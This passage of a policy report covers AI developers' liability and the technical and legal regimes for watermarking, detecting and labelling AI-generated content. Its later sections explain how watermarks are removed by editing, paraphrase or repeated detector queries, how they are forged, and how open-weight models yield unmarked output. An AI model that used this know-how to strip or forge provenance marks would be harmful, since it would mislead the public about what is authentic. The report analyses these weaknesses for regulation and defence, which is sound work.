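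The EU's power to recall a model would only partly contain one with open weights. The Commission could make a provider delete the weights from its own website and ask hosting companies to do the same. That would reduce the number of new copies, which would help somewhat if most users are careless rather than malicious, but it would do little about a criminal group that already had the file. An emergency power over open-weight models is therefore useful mainly before release, while the developer still has the only copy.

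### Duties of care and liability

Congress could also rely more on courts by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. The Institute for Security and Technology favours liability for severe harms as a backstop to other rules, with no blanket exemption for companies that have followed those rules. Representative Ro Khanna has called for company liability and criminal penalties, according to Gold.

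The Senate draft would create a statutory duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test the products, according to Rozen. A company would therefore have to show that it was taking care before anyone had shown a lapse. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

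Courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a better-confined test environment costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion incident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It reduces the expected loss by $10 million, twice its cost, so a reasonable company would pay for it. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely for AI, but cheap precautions against large losses pass this test under almost any plausible estimate.

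Industry practice is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry didn't supply them. By the same reasoning, an AI company would not escape liability just by showing that its rivals confined their models equally badly.

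With liability, nobody has to predict every danger. A court examines one incident after it has happened, with access to the company's records. But victims may struggle to prove causation. If a criminal uses a chatbot to help write malware, the developer can argue that the criminal is to blame and could have got the same help elsewhere. Causation is easier to prove in incidents involving agents. When a company's own experimental agent breaks into someone's server, there is no outside criminal for the company to blame.

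Some proposals would offer developers a safe harbour, which is protection from lawsuits for companies that meet a standard. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers this protection in personal injury cases if a licensed private body had certified their models. Supporters argue that this gives companies a reason to pay for serious checks and lets them know in advance what the law requires. However, a company would have little reason to do more than the certificate required, and if the certifying body had missed a danger, the victims would bear the loss.

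A weaker protection would make more sense. The law could presume that a certified company had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, for example by showing that the company had hidden test results from its auditor. Even that presumption should probably wait until auditors have a record of finding real problems. The FRONTIER Act instead shields licensed verifiers, but not developers, from most lawsuits, so someone injured by a model could still sue the company that built it under general state law.

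On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models before a catastrophe occurs, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Public Citizen had signed the September letter asking the Senate for mandatory safety standards, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

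Those warnings are awkward for the companies but don't show that any particular practice is unlawful. The plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property, as California's unfair competition law requires when private parties sue. The state's supreme court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023, when it held that an organization can qualify by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Even so, a judge may hesitate to halt a whole industry's research under a general business statute. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, also cites the unfair competition law. It has a better chance of producing an order because he does not need to show a financial loss and can point to specific incidents at one company.

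## How AI-generated content is marked and detected

Rules on AI-generated content depend on technical methods that are still developing, and each method fails in at least one fairly common situation. A provider can attach a signed record to a file, hide a signal in the content, or keep a record of what its models produced. Software can also try to recognize unmarked AI-generated content.

| Method | Where the evidence is | Who can read it | What removes or defeats it |
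|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Attached to the file | Anyone with C2PA software | Screenshots, format changes, many uploads |
| Invisible watermark | In the pixels or sound | Anyone with access to the provider's detector | Very heavy editing, or regeneration by another model |
| Text watermark | In the choice of words | Anyone with the key or access to the detector | Rewriting, translation, short excerpts |
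| Fingerprint or log | In the provider's database | The provider | Heavy editing, or deletion of the record |
| Detector that needs no mark | In traces that AI models tend to leave | Anyone with the software | Editing, and newer models that leave other traces |

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a model finishes an image, the provider's software writes a short record of how the model made it and computes a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the image. The software then signs both with a private key that only the provider has. A viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key and recomputes the hash to confirm that the record belongs to this image.

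Anyone with C2PA software can read the record, and a forger would need the provider's private key to fake one. Camera makers use the same standard, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), so photographers can use it to support a claim that a picture is genuine. But the signature only proves who signed the record, so a dishonest signer could still put false information in it.

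The record is also very easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and OpenAI says that uploading the picture, resizing it or changing its file format can also remove the metadata. Most people who remove metadata probably do so by accident. Plain text can't carry metadata, so copying a paragraph out of a signed PDF leaves the metadata behind.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

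An invisible watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google DeepMind uses for images. An encoder network makes slight changes across a finished image, and a decoder network looks for those changes and produces a score indicating whether the image is marked. Google trains both networks on images altered in many ways so that the mark survives editing. The decoder also reads a payload, a hidden message that can identify which company's model made the image. The payload is 136 bits long in the version Google offers to partners.

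Because SynthID's encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any image model. SynthID leaves some images unmarked, such as logos in flat colours, because people would see the changes. For audio, it hides its signal in the sound wave. It marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately, so a check may find a mark in ten seconds of speech but none in the frames, as Rijo describes in *Explaining SynthID* (2026).

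Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits, such as cropping, compression and added text. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag 0.1 percent of unmarked images. With every edit at its most severe, the decoder still found 99.72 percent of the marks, compared with 83.37 percent for the best competing system. In the hardest category, combinations of edits, SynthID found 98.06 percent of the marks and the best competitor found 55.96 percent.

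Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. After the same severe edits, the decoder read about 98 percent of the payload's bits correctly. If the errors were random, it would read all 136 bits correctly only about 7 percent of the time. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the most damaged images and a provider can add redundant bits to correct some errors. Even so, it may be possible to tell that an AI system made a badly damaged image but not whose system it was.

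These are Google's own results, and they cover everyday edits, not deliberate attacks. Outside tests have been smaller and their results less favorable. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, found that SynthID's detector missed a Google AI image when someone photographed it on a screen. It also cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detector failed to recognize some of Meta's own images after cropping. In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that offer AI generators. The testers could not find a dedicated public detector for seven of them, and only one of the available detectors recognized every test image from its own company's tool.

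Google opened its detector for SynthID watermarks to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). More than 180 billion pieces of content carry the watermark, including some from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). A public detector is much more useful to journalists and voters than a private one, but it also lets an attacker test whether an edit has removed the watermark. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many checks a user can make per second, which slows this trial and error.

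### A watermark made of word choices

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time from several plausible candidates. A text watermark puts a pattern into those choices. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. If each token is treated as a word, it works like this:

1. Before each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to pick a fraction g of the vocabulary as "favoured". The favoured words change at every position.
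2. It raises the scores of the favoured words a little, and the model then chooses as usual.
3. To check a text later, a detector with the same key works out which words were favoured at each position and counts how many of them appear.

A person writing without the key would still use favoured words by luck, about a fraction g of the time. In a text of T words, the expected count is therefore gT. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from that average, is √(T g (1 − g)). The detector computes how many standard deviations the actual count is above the expected one:

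z = (favoured count − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The detector classifies the text as watermarked if z exceeds a chosen threshold. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) still uses this test to study how well detection works.

An unmarked text of 200 words with g = 0.25 should contain about 50 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.12. If the detector counts 90, z is 40 / 6.12, or about 6.5. On the usual bell curve, about one in 30 billion unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

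The bell curve is only an approximation this far from the average. An exact calculation for the same example gives about one in 1.5 billion, twenty times the bell-curve figure. Both figures assume that every word is an independent draw, but real texts repeat phrases. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that tests based on z produce more false positives in practice than the theory predicts.

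Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts because these contain too few word choices. A 40-word text with the same share of favoured words would contain 18 of them instead of the expected 10, and z would be only 2.9. About 1 unmarked text in 200 would score that high by chance. The EU's code of practice exempts text of under 200 tokens from watermarking, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

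Editing weakens the signal too. Suppose only the preceding word determines which words are favoured at each position, and an editor replaces 50 non-adjacent words in the 200-word text. Each replacement disrupts its own position and the next, so favoured words appear at 100 positions only as often as they would by chance. The expected count of favoured words falls from 90 to 70, and z from 6.5 to 3.3.

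OpenAI found that its text watermark detector caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, but only 17 percent after a quarter of the words had changed, as Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). However, Adobe cites follow-up work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in which a watermark survived paraphrasing by people and machines, although the detector sometimes needed considerably more text to find it.

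*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that a provider could make the mark stronger by favouring the chosen words more heavily, but the writing would get worse. Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, largely avoids this trade-off. It draws several candidate words using the model's own probabilities, then picks one through rounds of comparison based on secret scoring functions. On average, each word appears about as often as it would without the watermark, but the words picked score unusually well, which a detector with the key can measure. Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference.

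No text watermark can leave much of a mark where the model has no real choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one sensible continuation. Code and factual passages contain many such places. If Claude only corrects the grammar in somebody's essay, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected. A translation by Claude does carry a mark, even when a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. Finding the mark therefore shows that Claude probably processed the text, but not that it came up with the ideas.

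Members of the public mostly can't yet check for themselves whether text is AI-generated. Anthropic limits its text detector to eligible organizations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and to businesses with duties under the AI Act, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI is also starting by giving access to researchers. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

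### False alarms at large scale

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when most of the content checked is unmarked. If a platform checks one billion passages and 1 percent of them, or 10 million, carry a company's watermark, a detector with OpenAI's reported rates would find 80 percent of the marked passages, or 8 million. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 990 million, or 9.9 million, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

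If people changed a quarter of the words in every marked passage, the detector would find only 1.7 million of those passages, and about 85 percent of its flags would be false. A teacher who punished every student whose essay was flagged by such a detector would punish many who had done nothing wrong.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and the same 80 percent detection rate, only 11 percent of the alarms would be false. But a detector with a stricter threshold usually misses more marks, especially in short or edited texts. Google's image system compares an image's score with the scores of images known to be marked or unmarked. It partly deals with this trade-off by giving no verdict when the result is unclear.

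Having many separate detectors makes false alarms more common. Each company has its own key, so someone who wants to know whether any AI system wrote a passage has to try every detector. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked passages, about 18 percent of those passages will trigger at least one false alarm. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) suggests a central verifier that would send a text to each participating provider. This would save users a lot of work, but each detector would need a much lower false-positive rate for the combined answer to be reliable.

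### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can also keep a record of its content instead of marking it. The record can be a log, which stores the output itself, or a fingerprint, which is a condensed description of a picture or recording. Similar files are designed to have similar fingerprints, so when someone submits a picture, the provider computes its fingerprint and searches its database for a close match. Fingerprinting suits audio and visual content best, according to PLMJ's *Informative Note*.

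A fingerprint is stored in the provider's database, so nobody can strip it from the file. Heavy editing can still prevent a match, and the search becomes less reliable as the database grows. If two unrelated pictures matched by chance once in a trillion comparisons, a search through 180 billion fingerprints would return a false match about one time in six. Gowal and colleagues conclude that providers need rules for how long to keep fingerprints, but a provider can no longer recognize a picture after deleting its fingerprint.

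Logging a model's output creates a privacy problem, since the provider has to store what people produced with it, which may include medical letters or private messages. Outsiders can't search the logs themselves, so they have to trust the provider's answer about whether its model produced the content.

### Detectors that need no mark

Some detectors look for traces that AI models leave by accident. Google sells businesses a service that examines an image's pixels and noise for unusual patterns, according to InfoQ (2026). Nvidia has a similar detector for video, which scores each frame and the video as a whole. Text detectors such as Pangram look for stylistic patterns, including phrases that language models overuse.

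These detectors are the only option for content that was never marked, and one detector can cover many companies' models. But Gowal and colleagues consider them generally less reliable than watermarks, and expect detection to get harder as generators improve. Even when a detector is right, it usually can't identify which model made the content. The EBU had mixed results with Nvidia's demonstration detector, which was still new.

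Forensic tools may help to catch people who tamper with watermarks. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers five public attacks on image watermarks, distinguishes removing a watermark from leaving no sign of the removal. An attacker might defeat the watermark detector and still leave traces that a forensic tool could find.

### Removing and forging marks

An attacker may remove a mark to pass off an AI image as a photograph, or forge one to make a real photograph look fake. Forgery may do more damage to public trust. For example, a politician caught on camera could add an AI company's watermark to the footage and cite the detector's result as proof of innocence.

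*Reject and Report* (2026) shows that image watermarks are still far from preventing forgery. Some schemes use the same hidden pattern in every image, so an attacker can learn it by comparing many images. A newer kind of watermark is designed so that nobody without the key can detect it, but the detector for one such scheme accepted up to 46 percent of one type of forgery. When it did reject a forgery, it gave the same result as for an unmarked photograph, so the model's owner would not know that anyone had tried to forge the watermark.

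Watermarks that resist removal are often easier to forge. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) tested two well-known image watermarking schemes. Stable Signature resisted forgery but was easy to remove, while Gaussian Shading resisted removal but was easy to forge. The paper's own method verified ownership correctly in 99 percent of cases under removal attacks and 96.3 percent under forgery attacks. This is promising, but attackers have had little time to adapt to the new method.

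Puccetti finds the same conflict in text. A watermark that survives editing will also survive a malicious edit. Someone could insert one false accusation into a marked article, and the detector would still attribute the whole text to the AI company. Adding signed metadata doesn't fully solve this, because the attacker can remove the metadata first. For images, Gowal and colleagues suggest a stronger check that attributes a picture to the provider only if it carries the right watermark and matches a stored fingerprint.

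*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. The main assumptions are that the attacker can tell whether a changed version is still good, and can make random changes that often preserve quality.

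The proof relies on the need to avoid false positives. A good answer to a question has an enormous number of equally good alternatives, and the detector must treat nearly all of them as unmarked, or it would constantly flag human writing. An attacker who keeps making small changes to a marked answer, and discards any that reduce quality, will eventually reach an unmarked one without needing the secret key. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on three text watermarks and two image watermarks, and expected their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improved.

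Under the theorem, some attacks may still be slow or expensive. Google says it aims to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale, which is possible even when perfect security is not. A removable watermark can also work well for the many people who share AI pictures without intending to deceive. It offers much less protection against a well-funded group trying to sway an election, and such a group may not need to build its own removal tools. InfoQ (2026) reported that developers released open-source tools to counter text watermarks within hours of a rollout in August 2026.

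### Open-weight models and missing marks

People who want unmarked content can use an open-weight model instead of trying to remove a watermark. The watermarks used by Google and Anthropic depend on software that runs alongside the model or after it. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs the model on their own computer can leave that software out.

Developers can instead train a model so that its weights produce the mark, an approach to image watermarking that *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) mentions. This would probably make content identifiable when users run the model unmodified. But Puccetti points out that individuals can retrain open-weight models, which might weaken or remove the mark. Publishing the detector is also risky because an attacker can study how it works instead of inferring this from its results.

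A missing mark therefore does not show that a person made something. The content may come from an open-weight model, or from an older model whose provider hadn't started marking its output. Uploading the file may have stripped its metadata, or the passage may be too short to carry a detectable mark. The person checking may have used the wrong company's detector.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, and a detector finds marks in 60 percent of those 500 and raises no false alarms. It would identify 300 AI-generated pictures and miss 200. A picture with no detected mark would therefore still have a 29 percent chance (200 in 700) of being AI-generated. The chance would be higher for a picture made to deceive, since its maker would have had a reason to choose a tool that doesn't mark its output.

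## What labelling laws require, and of whom

Laws on marking and labelling AI-generated content differ in whom they regulate. Suppose a user asks a company's video generator for a realistic clip of a mayor announcing that the tap water is unsafe, then posts it on a platform. The EU puts duties on the company that supplied the generator and on some users, California on the supplier and the platform, and China and India on all three. South Korea regulates businesses that offer AI products and services, but not their customers.

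| Law | Start date | Company that supplies the generator | Person who posts the video | Platform that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | Marks the file and offers a detector | Labels deepfakes, unless the use is purely personal | No duty under Article 50 |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Adds a visible label and hidden metadata | Declares that the video is AI-generated | Checks for metadata and adds its own notice |
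| California SB 942, amended by AB 853 | 2 August 2026; 1 January 2027 for platforms | Adds a hidden mark; offers a visible label and a detector | No duty | Preserves provenance data and shows it to users |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Adds a visible label and, where feasible, permanent metadata | Declares it to large platforms | Large platforms check the declaration and add a label |
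| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Tells users that they are using AI and labels the output | No duty as an ordinary user | No duty as a platform |

### The supplier's duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a generative AI system to mark the system's text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as AI-generated. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), both the pictures and the soundtrack of the mayor's video need a mark. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably follow them.

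A company that retrains somebody else's generator and sells it under its own name becomes a provider too. Article 50 applies to complete systems, including open-source ones, but not to bare models, so someone who publishes only the weights of a video model has no duty to make it produce marked videos.

WITNESS (2026) complained that people intent on spreading disinformation would face "zero friction" under the second draft of the EU's labelling code. It wanted developers to build marking into a model during training, people who adapt the model to preserve the marking, and hosting sites to make sure the models they distribute keep or add it. The final code only encourages developers to do the first of these.

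Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that leave the substance of the user's material alone. The European Commission includes removing noise, blurring faces, correcting grammar and colouring black-and-white film in this group. Summarizing a text, replacing a face or inserting a person into a photograph does require a mark. Translation doesn't, so Claude's watermark in its translations goes further than the guidelines require. Source code is also exempt, as is strictly technical output that stays inside a business.

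Chinese suppliers must add a visible label and metadata that names the supplier and gives the content a reference number. A video must carry the visible label on its opening frame and near the player. A supplier may omit the visible label at a user's request once the user accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a log for at least six months. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so a screen recording could lack any hidden label.

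California's SB 942 applies to images, audio and video, but not text, from generators with more than one million monthly users. Suppliers must embed a hidden mark that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and must let users add a visible label. A supplier that licenses its generator to another company must require the licensee to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it.

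India's rules, notified on 10 February 2026, cover realistic synthetic audio and visual content. A draft from October 2025 would have required the label to fill at least 10 percent of the picture, but the final rules require only that it be prominent. South Korea requires a clear notice on content that people could mistake for reality, such as the mayor's video. For less deceptive output, the supplier can use a machine-readable mark if it also tells the user that AI made the content.

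### What the EU code adds

Article 50(2) requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't name a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), finalised on 10 June, sets out how signatories can meet that standard. No single technique is yet good enough for pictures, sound and video that circulate online, so signatories must normally use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark.

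Signatories must also offer a free detector. A company with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but it may never charge journalists, researchers or regulators. Companies may limit text detectors to verified experts for now, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. A company that shuts down must hand its detector to the authorities so that they can still check old content.

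The marks and detectors have to withstand screenshots, compression, paraphrasing, and somebody filming a screen, but the code sets no minimum score. Until recognized benchmarks exist, each company tests its system against its own benchmarks. One signatory's watermark might survive 95 percent of screenshots and another's 60 percent, and both companies could claim to comply. A regulator would then have to show what the state of the art allows, which is difficult when the companies hold most of the evidence.

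By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can route queries to the right detector through a common interface, put a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, run a shared detector, or use another method that works equally well. A signpost would avoid many of the false alarms that build up when someone tries twenty detectors in turn, but only if nobody has removed it.

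The drafts were stricter than the final code in some places. The first, from December 2025, expected providers to use fingerprints or logs where necessary, according to the CADE Project's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*. The final code makes these optional and doesn't let them replace the required marks. Freshfields notes that the second draft, from March 2026, made a publicly readable watermark mandatory, but the final code makes it one of the four ways to connect detectors. The final code also dropped a common classification of content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", which was probably wise, since a film editor who uses AI in many small steps would struggle to say which category applied.

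### The person who posts the video

Article 50(4) requires a deployer, the person or organization that uses the AI system, to label a deepfake so that people can see or hear the notice without special software. The supplier's hidden mark does not meet this requirement. If the mayor's opponent commissions the video from an advertising agency and leaves the use of AI to the agency, the agency is the deployer, and its employees have no separate duty to label the video.

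The Act exempts people using AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission's draft guidelines excluded publicly available deepfakes from this exemption, but its final guidelines list deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media as exempt. A resident who posts the mayor's video as a prank would therefore not have to label it, while an influencer who regularly earns money from such clips would.

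The final reading fits the Act's wording better, because an unpaid prank is hardly a professional activity. It is also more practical, since regulators could not realistically police millions of private accounts. But a false warning about tap water can cause the same panic whoever posts it. If the user is exempt, the public depends on the supplier's hidden mark, which will be missing if the prankster used an open-weight model without marking software.

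The European Commission defines deepfakes broadly. The Act refers to content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission includes anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented newsreader counts, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. An advertisement can count if AI makes the product look better than it is. This broad reading suits the law's purpose, but it stretches the word "existing", and a company fined over an invented person would have a reasonable argument in court.

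Bontcheva and colleagues specify a label built around the letters "AI". Deployers can design an equivalent or use one of three free EU icons: one for generated content, one for modified content, and one with only the basic letters. In user tests, people noticed and understood icons better if the icons included a word such as "modified". A deepfake video needs the label at the beginning, after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and at regular intervals where possible. Audio without a screen needs a spoken disclaimer or a recognizable sound that the deployer has explained to the public.

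In China, anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it, even if they post it as a joke and earn nothing from it. Indian users must make the same declaration on platforms with more than five million registered users. SB 942 places no such duty on the person posting, and South Korea's Act doesn't regulate ordinary users.

### Artistic works and edited text

The EU still requires disclosure of a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, but the notice must not spoil the work. A cinema could put the notice on the ticket, and a gallery could put it in the exhibition leaflet. If the work is partly informative, the ordinary rule applies, so a documentary with an AI-generated reconstruction of a real event will often need the full label. A feature film with an actor digitally made to look younger can use the lighter one.

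Article 50(4) covers text only if it is AI-generated or manipulated and published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A newspaper's AI summary of a town council decision needs a label, but a summary that a chatbot writes for one reader does not. Published text is also exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just the spelling, and the exemption is lost if AI substantively rewrites the text after the editor has approved it.

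This exception will be hard to enforce. The code requires publishers without existing editorial procedures to write a review policy and name who is responsible, but not to record each review. A regulator who suspects that nobody reviewed an article may therefore find only the policy, with no record of whether anyone followed it. Machine translation is also awkward, because its supplier need not mark it but a publisher may have to label it. The European Commission gives a human-reviewed translation as an example of text that escapes labelling, which implies that a publisher must label an unreviewed one.

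### The platform that shows it

In the EU, a platform that only distributes the mayor's video is not a deployer, even if the clip reaches millions of people. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels but cannot require this under Article 50. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. One measure it says they can take is to prominently mark deceptive images, audio and video, including fakes made without AI. However, a platform could argue that it had dealt with the risk in another way.

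China requires much more of platforms. A platform must check each file's metadata and tell viewers if it shows that the file is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user has declared the file AI-generated, the notice must say that it may be. If both are missing but the platform finds other traces of AI, the notice must say that the file is suspected of being AI-generated. The mayor's video could therefore get a notice even after losing its metadata, but a real recording could also get one by mistake.

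India requires large platforms to use technical tools to check users' declarations about whether content is synthetic, and to label content that is. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content risks losing its legal protection from liability for what users post. This gives platforms a strong reason to label too much, since wrongly labelling a genuine video harms them less than leaving a synthetic one unlabelled.

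AB 853, a 2025 amendment to SB 942, relies more on existing records. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data in a standard format, show users what it reveals, and avoid knowingly stripping it. They don't have to judge whether unmarked files are AI-generated. From the same date, sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required marks, which is close to what WITNESS wanted in Europe. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must include an option to record provenance data in new devices.

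### Signatories, deadlines and fines

By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed the EU's labelling code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on suppliers and 219 the section on deployers, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as suppliers. Amazon and xAI do not appear on the list of signatories.

Meta signed the labelling code, though a year earlier it had refused to sign the general-purpose AI code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the new signature as a continuation of labelling that Meta had done since February 2024. The labelling code probably required less of Meta because the company already had some of the tools.

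The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, though signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign can expect more questions and must show that their own methods work, for example by comparing them with the code measure by measure.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave generators already on the market by 2 August four more months, until 2 December, to start marking their output. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 27 July, six days before Article 50 began to apply. The extension did not cover newer generators or the duty to label deepfakes. It has now expired, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

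On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, whether or not the images are labelled.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is the same as for breaching the EU's rules on general-purpose models, except that small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000, or 3 percent of its turnover. SB 942 sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000, and its government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

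### Why these laws reach so many companies

Labelling rules concern many companies that don't train frontier models. Only about five companies do, but the signatories of the EU labelling code include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and a Hungarian insurer. Labelling laws depend on what the content looks like, and a small, cheap model can produce a convincing fake of a mayor. The EU therefore sets no minimum for training compute or revenue. SB 942 does have a user threshold, but a company could exceed it with a popular image app whose model cost little to train.

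A frontier developer that also sells a chatbot or image generator has to comply with both kinds of law. In the EU, for example, OpenAI must assess systemic risks from its most capable models and mark what ChatGPT produces. The two duties can overlap, since the European Commission says marking built into a model may be one of the developer's measures against systemic risk. The AI Office also supervises marking when a company builds its product on its own general-purpose model, so OpenAI can deal with one office on both duties.

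In California, a developer whose frontier model only writes text could fall under SB 53 but not SB 942. South Korea regulates safety and labelling in one statute, which sets safety duties for advanced models trained with at least 10^26 operations and labelling duties for generative AI businesses of any size.

### The federal alternative to SB 942

The Great American AI Act draft would replace SB 942's watermarking requirement with voluntary provenance standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

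NIST could help a great deal with the technical problem, since platforms and detectors work better when everyone uses the same format. But a voluntary standard can't make an unwilling company mark its output. The EU is trying to combine a legal duty to mark with a voluntary code on how to do it.

The draft would also preserve state laws on activities after a model's deployment, including distribution. The platform duties in AB 853 might therefore remain in force while the supplier's duty to mark content ended. Platforms would then have to look for marks that no American law required anyone to add. Companies that serve Europe would probably still add them, because making separate versions for each market costs money, but companies that sell generators only in the United States could stop.

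### Objections to compulsory labels

In the United States, a law that forces people to label what they publish may violate the First Amendment. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed some compulsory disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information reasonably related to preventing deception. Political speech gets stronger protection. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after the maker of a parody of Kamala Harris sued. The law required a label in text as large as the largest other text in the video, and the label would have filled the screen of the parody.

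SB 942 avoids much of this problem because it requires a company to add a hidden, factual mark to its own product's output and lets the user decide whether to show a label. The EU's rule for deployers would be harder to defend in an American court because it requires a visible notice on the speaker's own message. A requirement to put a small factual label on an advertisement would have a good chance of being upheld, but a requirement to put one on a political parody might not.

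Satire is hard to label even under the EU's lighter rule, which applies only if the satire is evident to the audience. Some satire works because viewers briefly believe it, so an early notice spoils the joke, but someone who sees only a ten-second excerpt may miss a later one. The code doesn't resolve this, because it lists end credits as a possible place for the notice but also requires disclosure no later than the viewer's first exposure. Online, the code allows a notice beside the video, which is a sensible compromise, though people may repost the clip without it.

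Privacy is a stronger objection to China's labelling rules than to the EU's or to labelling in general. A mark that identified the author could expose a dissident who used AI to disguise a voice. The European Commission says that providers should not process information about a creator in order to mark content, and the code requires them to delete files submitted to a detector immediately after the check. In China, the reference number in the metadata and the log of unlabelled output could help the authorities trace a user, especially because Chinese online services must verify users' identities. Labelling AI content doesn't require that kind of record.

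Compliance costs fall hardest on small suppliers. Under the EU guidelines, regulators can consider the cost of a technique, but its technical feasibility does not depend on a company's resources, so a start-up cannot argue that marking is infeasible because it lacks engineers. It can use a marking tool from its model supplier or another company, but it remains responsible if the tool fails. Deployers can add a free icon at little cost, but deciding which of thousands of images need one costs more, and the Commission's broad definition of a deepfake makes that decision harder.

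## Whether labels are applied, and whether they change what people believe

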